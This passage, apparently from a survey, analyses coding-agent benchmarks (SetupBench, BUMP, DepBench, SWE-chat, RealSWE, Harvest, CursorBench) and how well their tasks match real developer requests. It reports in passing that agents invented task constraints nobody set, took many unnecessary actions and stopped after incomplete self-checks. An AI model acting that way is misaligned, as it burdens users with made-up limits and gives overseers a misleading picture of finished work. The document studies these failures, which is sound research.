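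Of the 257 invalid reports, 97 stem from user misunderstanding, 24 belong to third-party projects, and only 13 describe problems that a later version had already fixed. FixedBench therefore covers a small part of this group, although Ran and colleagues left out duplicates, which would probably include more fixed bugs.

The researchers asked agents to label reports as valid or invalid, and let them run code and read documentation. With only a general definition of validity, GPT-5 identified 55% of the invalid reports, Qwen3-235B 43% and Grok 4 34%. Adding a list of 13 common causes and a checking procedure for each type of issue raised these rates to 94%, 74% and 78%. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers derived the list partly from the reports they used for testing. The experiment also doesn't show how often the agents would have written a patch, because the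 researchers didn't ask for one.

### Are support questions issue resolution?

One objection is that a benchmark of repairs has no reason to include support questions. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 133 studies, describes the automated task as producing a patch that tests or other checks can validate. By that definition, the Ansible issue is a different kind of work, and SWE-bench can measure repair without it.

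But users file both kinds of issue in the same tracker, often in the same form. The Ansible user and the SymPy user who reported the `kernS` crash each described an error and showed the code that caused it. A reader couldn't tell from the form of the reports that the first was a user mistake and the second a bug. Developers also bring both kinds of problem to the same chat window. In a 2024 Stack Overflow survey that Kim, Garg and colleagues cite, 78% of developers wanted AI to help search for answers and 76% wanted it to write code.

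Even conversational benchmarks often still require a patch. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) starts each conversation with a deliberately incomplete request. Its builders revised 13% of the problems by hand so that the simulated user would ask for an issue to be resolved instead of asking an open-ended question.

The objection is sound for teams whose maintainers read every report first and give the agent only confirmed bugs. It is much weaker for a team that connects an agent directly to its tracker, because the agent must then sort the reports itself. A separate program could sort them first. With GPT-5, IssueLighter takes about two minutes and costs about 4.5 cents per report. It returns a verdict and a reason, but the user may still need help with the corrected line.

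## SetupBench and BUMP: configuration, dependencies and documentation

Some issues require changes to files other than source code. In MULocBench, 15% of issues involve configuration files and 24% involve documentation. Since 2024, researchers have found ways to test agents on installing software and upgrading its libraries, mostly by running a command and checking the result. Nobody has an equally good way to test whether an agent has corrected documentation.

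### What the prepared container hides

In a SWE-bench-style task, the benchmark's builders configure the project's environment in advance, as Jiang and colleagues describe. The agent therefore starts in a container that already has compatible versions of every library the project needs.

Suppose a user reports that a program crashes because the newest numpy has dropped a function. The container has an older numpy, so the crash doesn't happen there and no test fails. An agent could correct the version number in `requirements.txt`, but the tests use the libraries already in the container, so their results usually wouldn't change and a correct fix may get no credit.

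Builders have a good reason to fix the versions, since otherwise a task could break whenever a library published a new release.

### Starting from a bare machine

Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *SetupBench*, took the prepared container away. Their 93 tasks start in a bare Linux sandbox, where the agent has to install whatever it needs. In 54 of the tasks it has to get a public project working. Another 15 involve databases and 8 involve programs that run in the background, which leaves 16 about conflicts between dependencies, the outside libraries that a project relies on. (SWE-Compass's configuration tasks are narrower, since they start from a recipe that worked until the builders broke it.)

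Each task has a success command, a line of script that tests the machine the agent has set up. In one task, the agent has to start the database Cassandra, and the command `bin/nodetool status` can confirm that it is running. According to the instructions in the SetupBench code repository, testers should run the success command after the agent has finished, which matters because an agent can get a program working only in its own session. If it installs a tool but sets the tool's path only in its current shell, the next shell won't find the tool and the task fails.

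Arora and colleagues tested OpenHands on SetupBench. It succeeded on 38.9% to 57.4% of the project setups and 20.0% to 53.3% of the database tasks. Its main failures included leaving out development tools, inventing task constraints, and making changes to the environment that didn't last. Between 38% and 89% of its actions were unnecessary compared with what an efficient human would do.

Installation mistakes can also take a while to cause errors. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to set up DataHub, a data catalogue. The agent successfully installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. But this version had dropped an old hashing method that DataHub's web interface needed, and the error appeared only seven commands later. The paper's own system, also called HerAgent, divides an installation into stages, saves a snapshot after each stage that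 passes a check, and can return to the stage that caused a later failure.

The table gives results for SetupBench's 54 project setups.

| System | Model | Single rounds | Any of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | – |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.4% | – |
| HerAgent | GPT-4.1 | 48.1–64.8% | 70.4% |
| HerAgent | GPT-5.4 | 68.5–75.9% | 90.7% |

Li, Lu and colleagues compare HerAgent's 70.4% with OpenHands's 46.3%, a gain of 24 points. OpenHands probably had only one attempt at each task. If so, it is fairer to compare its score with HerAgent's average over three rounds, which is about 12 points higher.

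Even with the best single-round setup results, providing a prepared container can make an agent look more capable than it is. HerAgent with GPT-5.4 set up about 73% of the projects in an average round. If an agent did the same and then repaired 90% of the bugs in those projects, it would complete both steps about 66% of the time. The actual drop from 90% would be smaller, since an agent can sometimes fix a bug without running the program.

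The choice of success check can change setup scores even more. *EnvBench* (2025) judged Python setups by static analysis, which looks for missing imports without running anything. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports a later comparison in which 90% of projects passed this kind of check, but only 38% passed when a program imported the libraries. Agents make similar mistakes when they check their own work. In DeployBench, another benchmark the paper describes, 102 of 181 failures happened because the agent stopped too early, after checks that didn't cover the whole task.

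### How BUMP reproduces a broken upgrade

A working installation can break when one of its libraries changes. Many projects use bots, such as Dependabot, that open a pull request when a library has a new version. *BUMP* (Reyes, Gamage and colleagues, 2024) collects 571 library upgrades that each broke one of 153 Java projects built with Maven.

BUMP started with 5,364 pull requests that changed one line of a project's `pom.xml` file, the version number of a library, and failed the project's automatic checks. It rebuilt each project as it was just before and after the change, and kept the 628 cases where the first build passed and the second failed. It then dropped 42 cases with unreliable tests and 15 where the build system's settings caused the failure.

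BUMP stores each upgrade as two container images, one from before the change and one from after. Both contain all the libraries and build tools, so anyone can run `mvn clean test` offline and get the same result. The researchers confirmed this by running every image three times on both Linux and Windows.

In one BUMP case, the project biapi upgraded JasperReports, a library for producing reports, from version 6.18.1 to 6.19.1. The code no longer compiled because it supplied a whole number where the new version expected a decimal. Compilation errors like this make up 43% of BUMP, and failed tests make up 33%.

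Most of the remaining 24% broke a rule the project had set for its own dependencies. For example, dropwizard-pac4j requires its libraries to agree on one version of any further library they share, and upgrading only the web server Jetty broke that rule. The natural remedy is to change another version number, so a developer might well fix about a quarter of BUMP's failures without touching the code. SWE-bench Lite doesn't contain this kind of repair.

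### Adapt, pin or fix the library

The JavaScript program js-wacz used version 8.1.0 of glob, a library that finds files whose names match a pattern. Its code called a function named `glob.sync`. In version 10.3.3 the function's name is `globSync`, so the upgrade broke js-wacz. Its developers had three ways to respond:

- They could adapt their own code to import and call `globSync`.
- They could pin glob, which means staying on version 8.1.0 and going without later improvements and security fixes.
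- They could ask glob's maintainers to bring the old name back, or send them a patch that did so.

A developer chose the first option. Pinning can also be sensible, for instance just before a release, and fixing the library is best when the change was a mistake that broke hundreds of other programs.

A benchmark that checked only whether the build works would always reward pinning the dependency to its old version. In BUMP, reverting the one-line version change restores a state known to pass, so a repair study has to check that the project still uses the new version.

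In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) built a stricter check into DepBench, a benchmark of 203 upgrades in five groups of programming languages. They split each pull request into the version change, the developers' code fix and the new tests, then ran the project in four states.

| Library version | Developers' code fix | New tests | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Absent | Absent | Pass |
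| New | Absent | Present | Fail |
| New | Present | Present | Pass |
| Old | Present | Present | Fail |

The second and third rows show that the upgrade causes a failure and that the code fix resolves it. The fourth row excludes tasks where the developers' fix could pass the tests without the upgrade. In js-wacz, the new tests call `globSync` directly, so they can't pass with version 8.1.0.

These checks also catch wrongly labelled tasks. BeyondSWE, an earlier benchmark, has 120 dependency-upgrade tasks. When Luo and colleagues audited them, they found one, from the openbench project, whose pull request reorganised the code for multiple-choice evaluation and fixed the scoring of answers instead of repairing a broken upgrade. For DepBench, they kept only 4.4% of the 4,660 pull requests they collected.

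DepBench can score only the first of the three responses. Its instructions require the upgrade, so an agent that pins the old version fails, and the agent works on the program rather than the library. If the instructions left the choice open, scoring would require both the tests and someone who could judge whether pinning was reasonable for that project.

### Upgrade repair in 2025 and 2026

*VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark for replacing vulnerable libraries, points out that BUMP came without a way to score repairs. Researchers have used BUMP's broken projects to develop repair methods. *Byam* (2025) finds the line that caused the error, looks up what changed in the library, and gives both to a language model along with the error message. BigBag, another method that *VulnBump* describes, has an agent write reusable rules for transforming the code, and its developers tested it on 157 of BUMP's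 upgrades.

*DepRepair* (2026) reports that its method, using GPT-5.5, repaired 89.5% of a separate set of 95 broken upgrades. Codex repaired 87.4%, or two fewer upgrades. Adding the library's raw change notes to the input lowered Codex's repair rate to 73.7% and Claude Code's from 81.1% to 57.9%. Perhaps the relevant line was hard to find among the other changes.

DepBench is much harder and also shows how much the scaffold matters. Each percentage here comes from a single attempt at each of the 203 tasks.

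| Model | Copilot CLI | Codex | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.3% | 48.8% | 39.9% | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | – | 38.9% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.1% | – | 26.1% | 28.1% |

On upgrades, GPT-5.5 is six points ahead of Opus 4.8 in Copilot CLI but seven points behind it in Claude Code, so their ranking depends on the tool.

Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 87.4% on *DepRepair*'s set and 48.8% on DepBench, so "dependency repair" covers tasks of very different difficulty. DepBench's scores are probably lower partly because 70% of its tasks have hidden tests with changed expectations, so restoring a working build often isn't enough.

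In a task about GitLab, the new version of a library used a larger number type for identifiers. Both Codex and Copilot CLI changed the code that calls the library, but left a helper function that converted the identifiers back to the old type. Luo and colleagues had AI models label all 1,262 failures, and incomplete changes like this were the most common kind, at 36.5%. The labels are rough, since the first two models agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52).

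Another failure is more debatable. The database ArcadeDB uses a library called Gremlin, whose new version stops with an error when adding one to the largest number it can store. The old version returned a result. Codex and Copilot CLI both added code to preserve the old result, and failed because the hidden test checked for the error. The developers had accepted the new behaviour, which Gremlin's upgrade guide describes. But the instructions didn't specify which behaviour was wanted, and some maintainers would surely prefer an upgrade that didn't change what their users see.

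Adding upgrade tasks to SWE-bench Verified would probably lower models' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than GPT-5.5, scores 96.2% on Verified. If a tenth of the tasks were like DepBench's and the model only matched GPT-5.5's best result on them, its score would fall by about five points, which is more than the current gaps between the leading models. However, DepBench contains only upgrades that needed human work, and routine ones would be easier.

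Passing the project's tests also gives limited assurance that an upgrade is safe. Luo and colleagues describe a September 2026 report from Spotify that an automated upgrade had passed its safety checks and then failed in use. Generating extra tests has helped only a little so far. According to *VulnBump*, tests from a tool called BreakGuard caught at most 30.3% of BUMP's broken upgrades, nearly all of them crashes rather than subtler changes in behaviour.

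### Failures in continuous integration

Developers often find configuration faults through continuous integration, a service that installs a project and runs its checks after each change. Muna, Rafi and Chen (2026), in *CI-Repair-Bench*, collected 567 failures from 103 Python projects that use GitHub's version of this service. The model receives the log of the failed run instead of an issue. Its patch succeeds only if the whole process, including installation, formatting checks and tests, passes when rerun.

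The best of four models, GPT-5-mini, repaired 18.9% of the failures. Its results varied greatly by type.

| Type of failure | Cases | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Code formatting | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Code style rules | 208 | 37 (18%) |
| Failed test | 115 | 15 (13%) |
| Dependency conflict | 148 | 10 (7%) |
| Project configuration | 34 | 1 (3%) |
| System environment | 32 | 1 (3%) |
| Package installation | 48 | 0 |
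| Documentation | 4 | 0 |

A single run can have several types of failure, and it counts as repaired only when all of them are gone. This rule probably explains part of the low figure for formatting errors, which a program can usually correct automatically. It also means a model may have fixed more dependency conflicts than the table shows.

The models also had only one attempt and couldn't rerun the checks, even though a run often stops at its first error and hides the others. An agent that could install the project and try again would very likely do better, as would the larger models of late 2026. The order of the types is more informative than the percentages, because a formatting error message identifies the line to change, while a version conflict doesn't show which version to abandon.

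Muna and colleagues allow patches to configuration files, but they kept a failure only if at least one Python source file changed between the failing run and the next successful one. The benchmark therefore excludes failures that a developer fixed by changing only `requirements.txt`.

### When the fix belongs to another project

The upgrade benchmarks cover faults between two projects, but the repair is always in the project that uses the library. They do not cover cases like the PyTorch crash in MULocBench, where the faulty line was in InterHand2.6M.

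Executable checks could cover issues whose fix is in another project. A benchmark would have to supply both projects, let the agent edit either one, and run the code that crashed. Collecting such tasks is harder, because the issue and the fix are in different places and often not linked. MULocBench's 23 third-party issues would be a start. Models scored zero on them when they could see only one project, and a test with both available would be much more informative.

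*SetupX* (2026) works with several projects at once, but the agent's task is to install them. It grades the result from "Full" to "Shallow", using checks such as whether the packages install properly and whether the test program can find their tests. An agent could score well without being able to tell which of two projects contains a bug.

### Checking a manual

Installation and library upgrades now have workable executable checks, and configuration repairs are partly covered. Documentation mostly isn't, because a unit test can't check whether an explanation is correct. Ansible's manual could state that square brackets look for a built-in attribute before a dictionary entry, when the real order is the reverse, and every test would still pass. The documentation failures in *CI-Repair-Bench* are pages that won't build and comments in the wrong format, so a correctly formatted false sentence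 would pass there too.

Instructions are easier to check than explanations because someone can follow them. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* presents EnConda-Bench, which plants errors in projects' README files, which often explain how to install the software. It tests whether agents can diagnose the errors and still produce a working installation. This measures how well an agent copes with bad documentation, a skill similar to but distinct from correcting it.

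A benchmark could score the correction by running the commands on the edited page in a bare container. A simple script would have to run them exactly as written, because a capable agent might work around a wrong instruction unnoticed. HerAgent's results suggest that this test would be hard, since getting the software to work was evidently much easier than leaving behind instructions that worked. When Li, Lu and colleagues stopped HerAgent from writing its live repairs back into its installation script, its success rate on SetupBench's project setups fell from 90.7% to 25.9%.

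Most of a manual isn't commands, though. To score an explanation, a benchmark would need a list of facts that the new text must convey and a person or model to check them, much like CodeAssistBench's satisfaction conditions. It would have the same problem with unreliable judging, since CodeAssistBench's judge matched human engineers' verdicts only 61% of the time. None of the benchmarks discussed so far scores the wording of a documentation change in this way, so their results don't show whether adding such work would raise or lower an agent's overall score.

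## SWE-chat and RealSWE: comparing benchmark tasks with developers' requests

The comparisons with MULocBench and the runtime study use issue trackers as the standard for what a benchmark should contain. But developers can also type requests directly into a coding agent. Records of these requests contain much less debugging than issue trackers do, and more questions about code. The requests also leave out most of what an issue's author would explain, and this alone lowered the scores of seven models by 4 to 8 points.

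### What developers ask agents to do

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of sessions from public GitHub projects whose developers use a logging tool called Entire and agreed to publish the logs. The April 2026 release had about 6,000 sessions from 205 projects. By September, the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects and 589 users, with more than 229,000 prompts.

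A language model labelled each prompt with one of eight intents. The table compares the September figures with the nearest categories in the two tracker studies.

| Kind of request | SWE-chat prompts | MULocBench issues | Runtime-system issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging; failures and wrong results | 12% | 64% | 59% |
| New code; enhancements | 12% | 25% | 24% |
| Understanding code; usage questions | 18% | 11% | 10% |
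| Version control | 13% | – | – |
| Refactoring, testing and connecting systems | 14% | – | – |
| Other | 32% | – | 7% |

Even if every "other" prompt were about debugging, the total would be 44%, well below either tracker. The model's labels matched human judgment on 76 of 100 test prompts. The model was given each prompt without the surrounding conversation, so a reply that makes sense only in context would count as "other".

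The bigger problem with this comparison is that an issue usually describes a whole job, while a session averages about 13 prompts. Fixing one bug might take one debugging prompt, several questions and a request to commit the result. Counting only the first request in each session reduces this problem. Kim and colleagues did this for RealSWE, using 5,851 sessions from the earlier release. They found that 1,589 sessions (27%) opened with a request to debug or to create new code, the kinds of work that make up almost all of Verified and Pro. Some of the other sessions will have turned into bug fixes later.

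In another quarter of the September sessions, a human wrote all the committed code. The agent helped with understanding, debugging or version control, and a benchmark that scores patches can't measure that help.

SWE-chat isn't a representative sample of developers either. Its users are early adopters of a new tool, 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, and about 16% come from Entire's own project. When a user abandons the agent's work without committing anything, the log never becomes public, so failed sessions are probably underrepresented. The workload is also changing quickly. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines the earlier SWE-chat data with 14,789 sessions, mostly from code editors, across another 1,441 projects. Researchers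 can use this broader sample to check these shares.

### The same tasks with less explanation

For RealSWE, Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort the information in 718 opening requests from SWE-chat and 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Pro into a few categories. Of the SWE-chat requests, 427 were about bugs and 291 were about features.

| Information | Real requests that include it | Benchmark tasks that include it |
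|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour (bugs) | 5% | 74% |
| Steps to reproduce the problem (bugs) | 9% | 67% |
| Software environment (bugs) | 3% | 26% |
| Motivation (features) | 9% | 96% |

Requests with only a problem statement, or a problem statement and some additional details such as links, made up 88% of the real requests and 7% of the benchmark tasks. Real requests still averaged 1,427 characters, perhaps because some users pasted in long error messages.

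To measure the effect on scores, the researchers rewrote 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests from Verified and Pro. They chose tasks that contained every kind of information so that they could remove each kind separately. GPT-5.4 sorted the original sentences by kind and rephrased them as casual instructions. In the main test, about three-quarters of the tasks kept only the problem statement, and the rest also kept the additional details. One Django task became "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command."

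The project's code and hidden tests stayed the same, so a change in score reflects the request rather than a different kind of work. Each model attempted every version three times in the same simple scaffold.

| Model | Original text | Rewritten text | Change on bugs | Change on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −9.2 | −4.1 |
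| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −5.2 | −2.8 |

The average loss was 6.4 points overall, 9.1 on bugs and 3.7 on features. RealSWE has almost equal numbers of bugs and features. If 86% of its tasks were bugs, as in Verified, the same losses per category would average about 8.4 points.

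MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, and the other six models stayed in the same order. This could matter in practice, because MiMo costs 6.5 cents per rewritten task and Qwen3.7 Plus, which it overtook, costs 16.1 cents. But the evidence for the change is weak. Qwen's average score went from 1.0 point above MiMo's to 0.5 below it. Kim and colleagues report a larger shift of 3.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 7.3, because their statistical test counts a task as solved if the model succeeds in at least two of three runs.

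### What the missing information is worth

The researchers then removed one kind of information at a time, using the two DeepSeek and two MiMo models. Rephrasing alone made no consistent difference. For bugs, removing the additional details, the environment and the reproduction steps together lowered scores by only 1.8 points on average. Removing the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0 points. For features, removing the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was statistically significant for only one model.

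Reproduction steps help surprisingly little, considering that developers often ask for them. Perhaps an agent that can run the project works them out for itself. The desired behaviour is harder to work out when several repairs would be reasonable. It is fairly obvious in one rewritten Matplotlib task, where the agent learns that a selection tool forces the axis limits to include zero, but it isn't obvious for many other bugs.

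Part of the 8-point loss may come from the tests, however. Kim and colleagues merged Pro's lists of test requirements with the issues before sorting the text, and many of these requirements would probably count as desired behaviour in a bug report. Removing them can leave an agent with tests that check for details it has no way of knowing. OpenAI's annotators looked for this fault when they screened Verified. A real user who left out the same details might have accepted several different fixes.

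This could also help explain why feature requests lost less. Their problem statements already describe what the software should do, so the rewritten versions would mostly have kept the requirements.

### Are features harder, or is Pro harder?

The gap between bugs and features was 9 to 17 points on the original texts and 4 to 10 points on the rewritten ones. Neither gap shows that features are harder, because 82% of the features in the starting pool came from the harder Pro set, compared with 49% of the bugs.

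Kim and colleagues don't give this split for the final 381 tasks, but the pool's proportions show how much it could matter. DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved about 60% of the pool overall. Suppose that it resolved 80% of Verified and 47% of Pro, which gives the same overall rate, and that features and bugs were equally hard within each benchmark:

bugs: 0.51 × 80 + 0.49 × 47 ≈ 64%

features: 0.18 × 80 + 0.82 × 47 ≈ 53%

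The 11-point difference would come entirely from the larger share of Pro tasks among the features. DeepSeek's actual difference on the 381 original texts was also 11 points. The 80% and 47% are invented but plausible for a 2026 model, so the imbalance could explain the whole gap. The earlier estimate that Verified's shortage of features raises scores by 3 to 5 points depends on this gap, so it may be too high. Separate scores for bugs and features within Pro would largely show how much of the gap comes from the imbalance.

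### How sparse are requests in practice?

The 88% figure describes what users type in their opening message, which isn't always what the agent receives. Kim and colleagues removed 871 of the 1,589 opening requests because they judged that users hadn't written them. Of these, 523 were plans that Claude Code had drafted in its planning mode. Removing them makes sense for a study of how people write, but an agent starting from such a plan probably has plenty of detail. If the plans were counted as requests and all of them were detailed, about 51% of requests would be sparse.

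Users also add information later. RealSWE gives the agent one message and doesn't let it ask questions, whereas users in SWE-chat corrected or rejected the agent's work, or reported a failure, after roughly 46% of prompts. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, rebuilt tasks from recorded sessions and found that 87.6% depended on requirements that the user had added, clarified or changed after the first message. The 6.4-point loss therefore better reflects the effect of a vague first message than the share of work that fails in the end. Users still spend time on the corrections that a vague message makes necessary.

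Kim and colleagues didn't test the leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Stronger models may be better at inferring what a user wants, though they would still have to guess any arbitrary choice that a hidden test enforces.

RealSWE changes how the request describes the work but keeps the same merged, tested pull requests. It has no code questions, version-control requests or documentation fixes, so its results don't show how adding such tasks would affect a score.

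### Building tasks from production sessions

Companies that run coding agents can start from their own records instead of rewriting GitHub issues. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, describe how they did this at Meta, where developers share one very large codebase. Their method turns a request and the resulting code change into a task in five steps:

1. They take changes that developers merged after a single conversation containing a single prompt.
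2. They discard automatic messages and prompts that identify the merged change, since an agent could look up the answer. A language model sorts the remaining prompts into 17 types and rejects those that tests can't check, such as requests for explanations, documentation or purely visual changes.
3. They undo the merged change in the current codebase, and drop the task if later edits make this impossible.
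4. A service suggests tests that the change may affect, and a model removes the unrelated ones.
5. They run each remaining test three times without the change and keep it if the third run fails. The first two runs are there to absorb temporary faults in Meta's systems.

The team has to repeat this regularly, because old versions of the codebase stop working as Meta's tools and indexes expire. One round reduced tens of thousands of changes to the 132 tasks in a benchmark called Harvest. The agent receives the developer's exact words, and its success depends only on the tests.

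Harvest's mix of tasks differs greatly from Verified's. Refactoring and feature requests are the largest categories, ahead of bug fixes, and no category exceeds a quarter of the tasks. Hack, which Meta developed, replaces Python as the most common language. The median change is 39 lines, about the same as in SWE-bench. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of five models at 58.2%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about a point of it, and the lowest score was 42.9%.

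Harvest improves coverage of refactoring and features, but its test requirement still excludes documentation requests and questions. It also leaves out requests that never led to a merged change, which probably makes the tasks easier, since an assistant had already helped complete each one. However, none of the filters checks whether a different but correct solution would pass the tests, so some failures may be as unfair as those OpenAI found in Verified.

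### CursorBench

CursorBench, a benchmark from the company that makes the AI code editor Cursor, covers more of the work that doesn't end in a patch. Epoch AI lists code understanding, bug finding, planning and code review among its tasks, along with editing and refactoring. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), the tasks come from requests by Cursor's own engineers, which the company finds with a tool that traces committed code back to the request that produced it.

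*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on one of Cursor's models, reports a median prompt length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks it examined. The median task changes 181 lines, versus 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. One task in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* consists of an error trace and the word "fix". In another, a developer complains that a scoring job reports failure even when its second and third attempts succeed. The agent has to compare the code with production logs, ignore unrelated warnings, and trace the fault to a bug in the tool that builds the program.

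Cursor runs each task in a copy of its production setup and reports a correctness score and measures such as cost. It also judges code quality and how the agent behaves towards the user. A separate set of tests includes questions the agent should answer without editing code, so Cursor at least checks for the needless edits that FixedBench exposed.

### The cost of closed data

Meta can't release Harvest because it contains proprietary code. Jha and colleagues have published their classification prompts and annotation instructions, so another company can repeat the method on its own data. CursorBench is also closed. Keeping the tasks private makes it much less likely that a model has seen the answers, but outsiders can't check whether the tests are fair, recount the categories or rescore the models with a different task mix, all of which they can do with Verified.

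This matters most when the benchmark's owner also sells a model. In March 2026, Cursor's Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2%. When Cursor ran both models on SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus scored 75.8% and Composer scored 73.7%. Composer may be better at the work that Cursor's engineers do, which public benchmarks cover poorly. It may also have an advantage because CursorBench runs in Cursor's editor, and Cursor trained Composer with tools representative of that editor. Someone outside Cursor would need access to the tasks to tell these explanations apart.

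Public leaderboards don't provide an independent check, since Epoch AI takes its CursorBench results from Cursor. Scores are also hard to compare over time. GPT-5.4 scored 63.9% on the third version in March, while the best score on version 4.0 in November was 60.4%, according to LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026). The newer version is probably harder, since models are unlikely to have become worse in between.

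Lu and colleagues took a more open approach, using public session logs to build CropChat, a benchmark of 242 tasks from 61 projects in 14 programming languages. A model combines the requirements from all of a task's messages into a complete statement. Another model writes the tests, because 57.9% of the reference changes don't touch a test file. SWE-bench's rules would have excluded those changes. The best combination of model and scaffold solved 39.3% of the tasks.

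CropChat still excludes documentation-only changes, and it has no small repairs because it requires at least 100 changed lines outside the tests. Its statements are complete, so they also lack the vagueness that RealSWE was designed to reproduce. *SWE-Together* preserves more of the conversation by having a simulated user respond to the agent, but it relies on that simulation.

### Choosing a workload for comparison

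These sources describe different people's work, so a benchmark can match one and misrepresent another. An issue tracker is a sensible standard for an agent that will handle a public project's incoming reports, but a poor one for a team that asks an agent questions all day and rarely files an issue. Meta's requests are weak evidence of what a small company that writes Python would ask for, and Cursor's engineers, who build a coding agent, may use such agents quite differently from their customers.

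A team can also measure its own work, as Shayanfar and colleagues recommend, by calculating the spread, novelty and centrality of its completed changes and comparing the results with each benchmark's. This would show, for example, whether the team's "features" mostly add new files or alter existing functions. The method needs a finished code change, so it can't count questions, abandoned requests or advice that led to no edit. For those, the team would have to label a sample of its own agent sessions, including those that ended without a commit.
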